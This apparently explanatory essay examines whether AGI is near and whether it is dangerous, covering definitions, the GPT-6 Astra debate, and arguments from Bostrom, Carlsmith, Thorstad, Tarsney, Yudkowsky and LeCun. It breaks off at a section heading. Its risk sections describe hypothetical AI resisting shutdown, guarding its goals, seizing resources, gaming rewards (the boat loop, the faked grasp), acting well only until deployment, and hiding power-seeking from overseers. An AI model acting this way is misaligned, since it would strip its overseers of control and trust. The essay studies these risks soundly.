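# Is General Artificial Intelligence Something to Fear? The Worry and the Case That Machines Are Far from Human-Like Thinking

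## What general AI means, and the two questions in the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. There is no test for it that everyone accepts. Some researchers and heads of AI companies think that building one could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Others answer that machines are still far from thinking as people do, or that even very capable machines would stay manageable. By late 2026, machines had passed several tests designed to show the gap between machine and human thinking, and the two sides still disagreed about what that proved.

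A chess program that plays better than any person alive still lacks general intelligence, because it can do nothing else. A person can learn chess, then bookkeeping, then Portuguese. AGI researchers treat that capacity as something that can be described apart from any particular task, body or culture. A system that only reads and types could have it, and children in Lagos and Lima both have it, though they grow up knowing different things, because either could have learned what the other knows. Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, as Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*, so nearly every definition uses people as the standard.

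Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) began with a small group of outsiders in the 1990s, a lean time for the field. One of them, Ben Goertzel, remembers that people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase". The group fully expected machines to surpass people one day, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Popular usage has since conflated how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them, though the two vary independently. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but does nothing else, while the first large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn by predicting text, were barely articulate but would attempt almost any task.

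Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, as he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay. He reasons that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task, which sounds as narrow as chess, gains a much wider competence and can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. In people, language is a separate faculty, and patients with brain damage can lose their words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas says LLMs have no such clean division between language and reasoning, which makes people a poor guide here. If he is right, LLMs have the breadth that the "general" in AGI refers to. But his argument doesn't establish any particular level of ability, and most people who deny that AGI is here are asking about the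 level.

People also confuse human-level AI with human-like AI. A human-level system performs as well as people do, by whatever means, while a human-like system thinks or learns the way people do. A calculator far exceeds human level at arithmetic but is not human-like at all. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that generally intelligent machines already exist "by reasonable standards", and asked for fair comparisons free of anthropocentric bias. Their claim is about human-level ability, so a critic who replies that language models do not think as people do may be right without refuting it.

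### Three definitions

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, only the output matters, not how the system does the work or whether it learns while doing it.

The weak point of this definition is its reliance on economic value. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and whatever a society chooses to reward. Using it as the measure also places productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge. If a change in wages can turn a machine into an AGI, the definition describes more than the machine. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly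 went further and treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also offers a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI by learning rather than by work. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the human baseline for each level is the median number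 of actions taken by those who finished it.

"Efficiently" here refers to how much experience of the game a player needs, not to power use or the amount of text a model was trained on. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would count those too. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet, or use vast computing power on the simplest query; it would have read far less than people have and would learn better. A machine could match people on ARC Prize's measure of efficiency and still fall far short on Bach's.

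Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to offering a measuring instrument. For them an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of the human mind that psychologists drew from over a century of statistical work on test results. It gives them ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

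- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The AI system then takes adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

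*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that grades definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing the list in advance, so that nobody can claim success on a favourable subset. It adds that breadth in this scheme means coverage of many domains, rather than the transfer to unfamiliar conditions that ARC Prize seeks.

The weighting is easier to attack. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. Its speed alone earns it nine points towards AGI, though one may doubt that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent in any degree. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this. They write that a system could score 90% overall and still suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend reporting the whole profile. A score of 100% is still meaningful,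 but lower scores are hard to interpret, and a score of 57% does not mean that a system is 57% of the way to AGI.

Their scheme also blurs the line between human-level and human-like. They refuse full credit for what they call "capability contortions", where a strength covers for a missing ability. For example, a model might use a huge context window (the text it can take in at once) in place of memory, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. Someone who cared only about performance would ask whether these workarounds succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they don't, at least for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

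None of the three definitions is fully as abstract as the AGI pioneers had in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues set the body aside by deliberately leaving out motor skills and touch, but they admit that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. One sample question, for instance, concerns the Congress of Vienna. ARC Prize depends less on culture because its games require very little prior knowledge, but it achieves this only by limiting itself to games.

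### The "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it once had been in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

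Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, posted that "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus in turn for moving from the definition he helped write to ten requirements named in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything. Both complaints are fair. For decades the field changed what counts as intelligence after every advance so that machines would not qualify, and now companies with something to sell are trying to remove the distinction.

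Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI. Johnson went further and called the question "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". On the public evidence, she does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, the lack of a stable definition is a reason to withhold judgment rather than conclude that Astra is not AGI. Some definitions are precise enough to test the model against individually.

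By Agüera y Arcas's standard Astra is AGI, and so were its predecessors three years earlier. This is the one clear yes.

Astra meets part of ARC Prize's definition of AGI. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, so within these games it learns at least as efficiently as people. It solved nearly everything when OpenAI's harness (the software that controls what information the model receives and keeps) preserved its reasoning between steps. It solved considerably less in the plain harness, under which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed. The definition also covers "any skill", but the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

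OpenAI's president presumably has the standard in OpenAI's charter in mind, but there is little evidence that AI has met it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is as good as a professional's. The best score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which predates Astra, was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The record was 2.5% less than eight months earlier, so that figure may soon be out of date. But 15.8% is far from "most", and the index covers only work that a person can do remotely at a computer, while the charter's standard also includes physical work. On AutomationBench, one of the professional-work tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 41.4%, against 18.1% for its predecessor. Even very high scores would not show that AI had met the standard. Brand and Burnham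 (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such tests and found the tasks too well-defined and self-contained to show that a machine could take over a whole profession.

Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores on the ten abilities only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official score. Its memory score would be the interesting one, because in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search through earlier ones. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably class this as another contortion, because the model itself retains nothing. A person with amnesia can get a lot done with a well-kept notebook, and whether that person's memory counts as human-level depends on whether the test measures what they get done or what they can remember unaided.

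### Two questions, four positions

The dispute over Astra is entirely about the nearness question, which is how close machines are to human-level or human-like intelligence. The danger question is whether a general AI, once built, would threaten people. Answering one question does not answer the other. Someone can think that general AI is a century away and will be lethal when it comes, or that it is already here and no more dangerous than any other powerful tool.

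AI may become dangerous before it becomes general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or banks, or carry out AI research by themselves, which could set off the runaway improvement known as an intelligence explosion. While experts argued over whether Astra was AGI, for example, OpenAI had already placed it at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Fried explains that this means Astra can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

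Altman more or less answers yes to both questions. He told Axios (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026) that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expects progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers or users intend) to set the pace of releases from now on. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the opposite view. He doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence, and *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarises his position as the view that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures will contain them.

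| | General AI would be dangerous | General AI would be manageable |
|---|---|---|
| **Here or close** | Altman | Brockman, with reservations |
| **Not here yet** | Hendrycks and colleagues, with reservations | LeCun |

The placements in the table come with reservations. Brockman's company calls Astra its "most aligned model" and tells users that they can delegate to it with more confidence, which suggests that he thinks the risk is manageable, but the company also restricts the model's strongest hacking abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of particular dangerous systems, some of them narrower than AGI, and do not argue in that paper that a general AI as such would turn on people. Several of the most outspoken people in the September 2026 debate do not fit in the table. Huang's and Walsh's comments, for example, address only how near AGI is.

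*Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, examines where the two sides of the argument over AI's dangers diverge. Koçak and colleagues used 493 episodes, from 2018 to March 2026, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models independently broke each opinion about AI risk into the chain of premises behind it, filled in unspoken premises, and labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. A third model merged their results. The study then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 9,182 pairs in all, and looked for root contradictions, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

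Causal claims made up 40% of the roots and forecasts made up 26%, both well above their shares of the premises. Present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the roots. Values made up 11% of the roots, and definitions about 4%.

One host chose all the guests, and people tend to be less precise in interviews than in print. Language models also did the sorting, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. In a separate project, opposing experts argued with each other for months, and their dispute also stemmed from differing causal models and forecasts, with little moral conflict. If the 4% figure is even roughly right, agreeing on what AGI means would settle much of the dispute over Astra but change almost nothing in the argument about danger.

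As an example, the study compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They agree on the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

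## The case that general AI is dangerous

The fear of getting no second chance goes back at least to I. J. Good, a statistician who worked on code-breaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. But he also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John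 Good's*). Most of what later writers added concerns his condition that people be able to control the machine.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took up the argument decades later, notes that many people have since disputed this. Good's definition guarantees a better machine but not a fast succession of them. Suppose each generation of machines designs twice as fast as the one before, and the first improvement takes a year. If every improvement needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months, then three, and the whole series is over within two years. If each improvement needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third takes twenty-seven, so there is no explosion. Nobody knows which case AI research will resemble.

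Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe several feedback loops that could run at once, in which AI improves its own software, the quality of the chips it runs on and the capacity to manufacture them. They think the early stages are arguably visible, because coding agents already do so much of the engineering work in AI. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would at least slow the economic effects.

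An intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct mistakes. But speed alone doesn't make a machine dangerous, so the case for danger also depends on what the machine would be trying to do.

### Why intelligence might not bring good goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine clever enough to outthink everybody is not guaranteed to behave well. His orthogonality thesis says that intelligence and final goals (what an agent wants for its own sake) can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. By intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have all these skills even if its only final goal were to calculate the decimals of pi.

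The narrow definition of intelligence helps Bostrom answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally. Some philosophers hold that there are moral truths which motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and such a machine would presumably grasp them. Bostrom can accept that these truths exist, but he replies that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the simpler example of a program built to lose at chess, which does not start trying to win as it gets smarter.

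This argument establishes only that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and decent goals might still go together in the systems people actually build. Bostrom suspected the opposite, because a simple goal such as counting grains of sand looked easier to install than human values. That was a natural guess in 2012, when people commonly pictured programmers writing a goal into the code. Developers now train models on human writing and human feedback, so the models start out much closer to human concerns than to counting sand, though a model may be able to discuss those concerns without sharing them.

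### Why most goals make power useful

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer play. It also has a reason to break into other machines for computing power that would improve its game, and to stop anyone from rewriting its goal, because it would then no longer pursue chess. Omohundro concludes that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", even though nobody instructed it to hurt people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

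Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. A modest final goal may not prevent such behavior. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recount them repeatedly, if it valued the extra certainty at all and lost nothing by checking.

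Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular versions tend to omit. An agent may not need more intelligence of its own if it has reliable advisers, and it may not find expansion worthwhile if its competitors are equally powerful. He also dislikes Omohundro's term "drives", since people file tax returns to avoid trouble rather than because they have a drive to file them. The common reply that machines have no drives therefore doesn't refute this version of the argument, which assumes only that a machine has a goal and can work out what would serve it.

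An experiment in a toy world shows that an AI system can learn to take control of resources without any direct reward for doing so. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, in rooms containing blocks and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or for finding. Both teams learned to seize the equipment. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them to climb in. Carlsmith, who describes the experiment, cautions that it isn't clear how much planning the players did, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from grabbing things.

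### How a bad objective gets in

Russell argues that people will build machines with harmful goals by accident, because they cannot spell out everything they care about. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which he imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the system has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. A weak system given the same incomplete instruction would be harmless because it couldn't carry out the plan, so the damage from an omission grows with the system's ability.

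Minor cases of AI systems meeting their stated goals in ways their designers didn't want are common. Carlsmith cites a boat-racing program that earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another system, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to hold its hand where it only appeared to the rater to be grasping it. Engineers can fix such faults easily once they see them. Carlsmith worries about advanced AI because people want it precisely for finding solutions they would never think of, and a designer who can't foresee a solution can't foresee which unstated wish it will violate.

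A system trained with a perfect measure of success can still learn the wrong goal. Carlsmith describes a system trained to reach the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody will notice until the arrow is somewhere else. The standard large-scale example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People still invented contraception, which lets them have sex without reproducing.

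Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic of the whole argument, objects that the cancer story assumes a future machine would take commands in a crudely literal way. He tried the story on GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model. When he gave it the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it listed sensible strategies. He also asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He adds that no existing case of an AI system's goal going wrong comes near the scale the argument requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

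His test is good evidence that language models understand what people mean. Carlsmith had already granted that advanced systems would, because understanding people is part of being capable. He doubts whether developers can make a system pursue what people mean for its own sake, and a conversation shows only what a model writes when asked. Russell's example is now a dated picture of how people instruct AI. The boat and the maze illustrate the present danger better, because developers still shape models by rewarding behaviour that scores well.

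### Carlsmith's six factors

Carlsmith's report organizes these ideas into six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. He gives each claim a probability, assuming all the claims before it are true. The last column below, calculated for this report from his figures, shows what the overall probability would be if the claim in that row were certain and his other figures stayed the same.

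| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
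| This grows until it permanently disempowers practically everyone | 40% | 12.8% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The result is most sensitive to the two figures of 40%. Raising both to 80% gives just over 20%. Lowering the chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into full disempowerment from 40% to 10%, with the other original figures unchanged, gives 1.3%.

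Carlsmith asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers, and his own estimates have varied widely. When he put in his low-end and high-end figures, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, a year after releasing the report, he raised the total to above 10% without changing the six factors in the text. If the arrival of such systems and the incentive to build them are treated as certain, the remaining four factors multiply to 9.9%, which is nearly the revised figure.

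Multiplying many probabilities is known to bias the result downward, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits the check is weak because he was used to thinking in six steps. He also regards his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the claims is false. For instance, scientists might build such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He acknowledges a possible bias in the other direction, since the friends and colleagues he discusses these risks with are selected for being worried about them.

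Critics can dispute almost any step of Carlsmith's argument. Those who think machines are far from general intelligence will reject the claim that such systems will be feasible by 2070. Others may doubt that anyone needs a planning agent if collections of specialised tools can do most of the work. This possibility accounts for most of Carlsmith's 20% doubt about the incentives to build such agents. Optimists about alignment can dispute that it is difficult, because training can heavily penalise visible power-seeking. Those who think society would cope can point out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control, and that smaller failures would give warning first. A few philosophers would even deny that losing control is a catastrophe, for example because whatever replaces people might be wiser.

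But halving any one factor still leaves a total risk of 2.6%, which is alarming for an outcome of this kind. To argue that the risk is negligible, a critic has to put one factor close to zero or lower several substantially. Halving all six brings the total down to 0.08%.

Carlsmith's fourth claim, about deployment, depends on people as much as on machines. He expects less cautious developers to deploy systems despite the risk and to put pressure on everyone else, and Rendall and colleagues think a race between the United States and China would put the same pressure on safety standards. A system might also behave well until it was deployed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), whose claims closely follow Carlsmith's, lists as a precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. A system that couldn't tell the difference would struggle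 to behave well only until deployment.

### From having a reason to acting on it

Carlsmith says the link between planning and power-seeking is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Thorstad attacks that link. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim. Bostrom, in his definition, moves from the first claim to the second with only the word "implying".

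Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might likewise have several goals that limit each other. Its goals would need to be badly wrong before it was willing to ruin humanity to achieve them. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is strictly speaking misaligned but doesn't threaten anyone.

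Carlsmith anticipated the comparison with people. He says few of them devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People may look unambitious only because power is hard for them to get, and a very capable machine would find it easy to get. But picking up a cheque harms nobody, unlike robbing a bank. Greater ability makes power easier for the machine to get without reducing the harm to others, so the argument still works only if the machine doesn't much mind what happens to them. It therefore depends largely on whether alignment is hard.

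Several researchers have tried to settle mathematically whether artificial agents would tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues defined the power of a situation as its average value across many possible reward functions, and proved that the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead to high-power situations. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds their assumptions about goals and environments too specific, and proves a more general result for agents that maximise expected utility. In his framework, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. He defines "larger" in four ways, and under each definition an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take the more powerful option as the less powerful one.

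However, many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One path lets an agent rule out any one outcome and then draws evenly from the other nine. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 25% chance, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster prefers the first path because it can rule the disaster out, while the second leaves the disaster about an 8% chance. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second path, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. Neither path simply gives more power, and we can't calculate which one an unknown agent will choose.

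Tarsney finds one important exception. Being able to bring about nearly any outcome with confidence is attractive whatever the agent wants, unless its prospects are already very good or gaining that ability would require giving up too much. The prediction that AI will seek power is therefore strongest for a system that could gain this much control, and much weaker for one with many rivals, as even the most powerful people have now. This is a problem for anyone who wants the argument to work without an intelligence explosion or a similar leap. Carlsmith, who plays down sudden leaps, can answer that many competing systems might still leave humans without power, much as chimpanzees lost control of their fate without any single human ruling the world. But that answer assumes the systems would seek power, and Tarsney doubts that we can predict this.

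The goals of real AI systems aren't random either, since developers choose the training, and Tarsney offers no argument that the results will resemble a random draw. He also observes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them would give way to anyone who asked for a different topping. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost anything. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and won't give way.

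*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if developers punish power-seeking whenever they see it, a system may learn to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching, because power often helps it to earn reward. It cites a 2023 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which the language models tuned to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. Carlsmith is somewhat hopeful that training might give an AI a blind spot about seeking power, much as the thought of murder rarely crosses most people's minds. But the system would have to understand well how useful power is and then never consider getting it, which he calls "a delicate dance".

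Thorstad shows that nobody has proved the strong claim, but it doesn't follow that the probability is low. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and so would much smaller chances. Thorstad's criticism is much stronger against the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. They say engineers grow a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than designing it part by part, and cannot tell what goals it has acquired. They expect those goals to match the training target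 only loosely, just as people, whom evolution shaped to seek energy-rich food, ended up inventing sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence with strange goals, they argue, would have uses for the matter and energy that people depend on, and people would lose any contest over them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but in this case nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

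The book's claim assumes the machine is built, so it should be compared with Carlsmith's last four factors, which together come to 9.9%. Some of the large difference arises because they are discussing different machines. Carlsmith's systems need only beat humans at some important tasks, and he expects them to face resistance from institutions, from well-behaved AI and from each other, while the book is about superintelligence. The rest comes from disagreement over how much confidence the comparison with evolution deserves. Carlsmith uses it too, but he observes that evolution wasn't trying to prevent power-seeking, whereas developers can try to. They can also test a system and change it before release. This is a reason to think a trained system's goals are uncertain, but the book's claim depends on their being almost certainly bad.

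Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the book the best attempt he has seen but finds its account of extinction weak. He says that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to everyone's death, and he has never seen this done with any sophistication. The objection is fair against the book's title, but it has less force against Carlsmith, whose catastrophe is permanent loss of control, whether or not anyone survives.

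### Who holds the worry now

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety said in its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk that reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman and others who were trying to build general AI. Marcus had signed a letter two months earlier asking for a pause in AI development, but he did not sign the statement. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports that he asked why the signatories were building AI if they really believed it might wipe people out. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it, as could Yudkowsky, who puts it much higher.

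In September 2026, two people from inside the industry gave more specific warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on leaving that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", in the words of the headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe, and gave a personal estimate of above 10% within the next decade. This is much bleaker than Carlsmith's revised estimate, which gives the same figure but covers the period until 2070 and includes outcomes that people survive.

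Marcus, who quotes both men, trusts Coxon's account of what researchers at these companies think, but doubts that their technical training taught them much about how wars go or how societies respond. That doubt seems right, and it applies to Hubinger's percentage, but not to what he says in the same post about alignment, which he works on every day. He wrote that Anthropic is trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to ...".

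## The case that current machines are far from human-like thinking

The lack of a plan for superintelligence is less urgent if nobody is close to building it, and Yann LeCun thinks nobody is. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He spent twelve years at Meta, then left to co-found AMI Labs. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides of a lecture he gave at Brown University in April, writes that there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans". But he advises scientists who want human-level AI not to work on LLMs. AMI Labs has raised a reported $1 billion to build an alternative, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, so LeCun also has a commercial interest in this view.

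### What a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text that a model trains on with what reaches a young child's eyes. He puts the training text of an LLM at 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, at three bytes each:

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person who read 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old, meanwhile, has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second, which makes two megabytes a second altogether:

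16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

So the child has taken in slightly more data than the model. LeCun repeated this comparison in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on November 30, and concluded from it that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He argues that text captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. A model trained only on text lacks an intuitive grasp of physics, space, and cause and effect.

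Visual data is extremely repetitive, though, since most of what a child sees at one moment is what she saw a moment earlier. If 99% of the stream were redundant, the remainder would be about 10¹² bytes, or roughly a hundredth of the text. According to digifella's summary of his position in *Yann LeCun's Argument* (2026), LeCun accepts that the data is repetitive and considers this an advantage. In self-supervised learning, the method behind both LLMs and his own systems, a model learns by predicting one part of the data from another, which works only when the parts are related. A stream of random numbers has no redundancy, so there is nothing to learn from it.

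This is a good reason to think that a child's visual experience is rich material for learning. But if repetition helps, a byte of vision and a byte of text don't produce the same amount of learning, so it means very little that the two totals are nearly equal.

People blind from birth receive none of this visual data, yet they grow up with full human intelligence. A defender of LeCun can answer that a blind child handles objects, hears them fall, and finds out what happens when she pushes something. That seems right, but the argument then depends on contact with the physical world instead of the 10¹⁴ bytes, and LeCun's calculation doesn't measure that contact.

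The comparison also uses a model trained only on text, while leading models now train on images and video too. LeCun thinks adding visual data isn't enough to fix the problem, because of the way these models make predictions.

### Predicting without words or pixels

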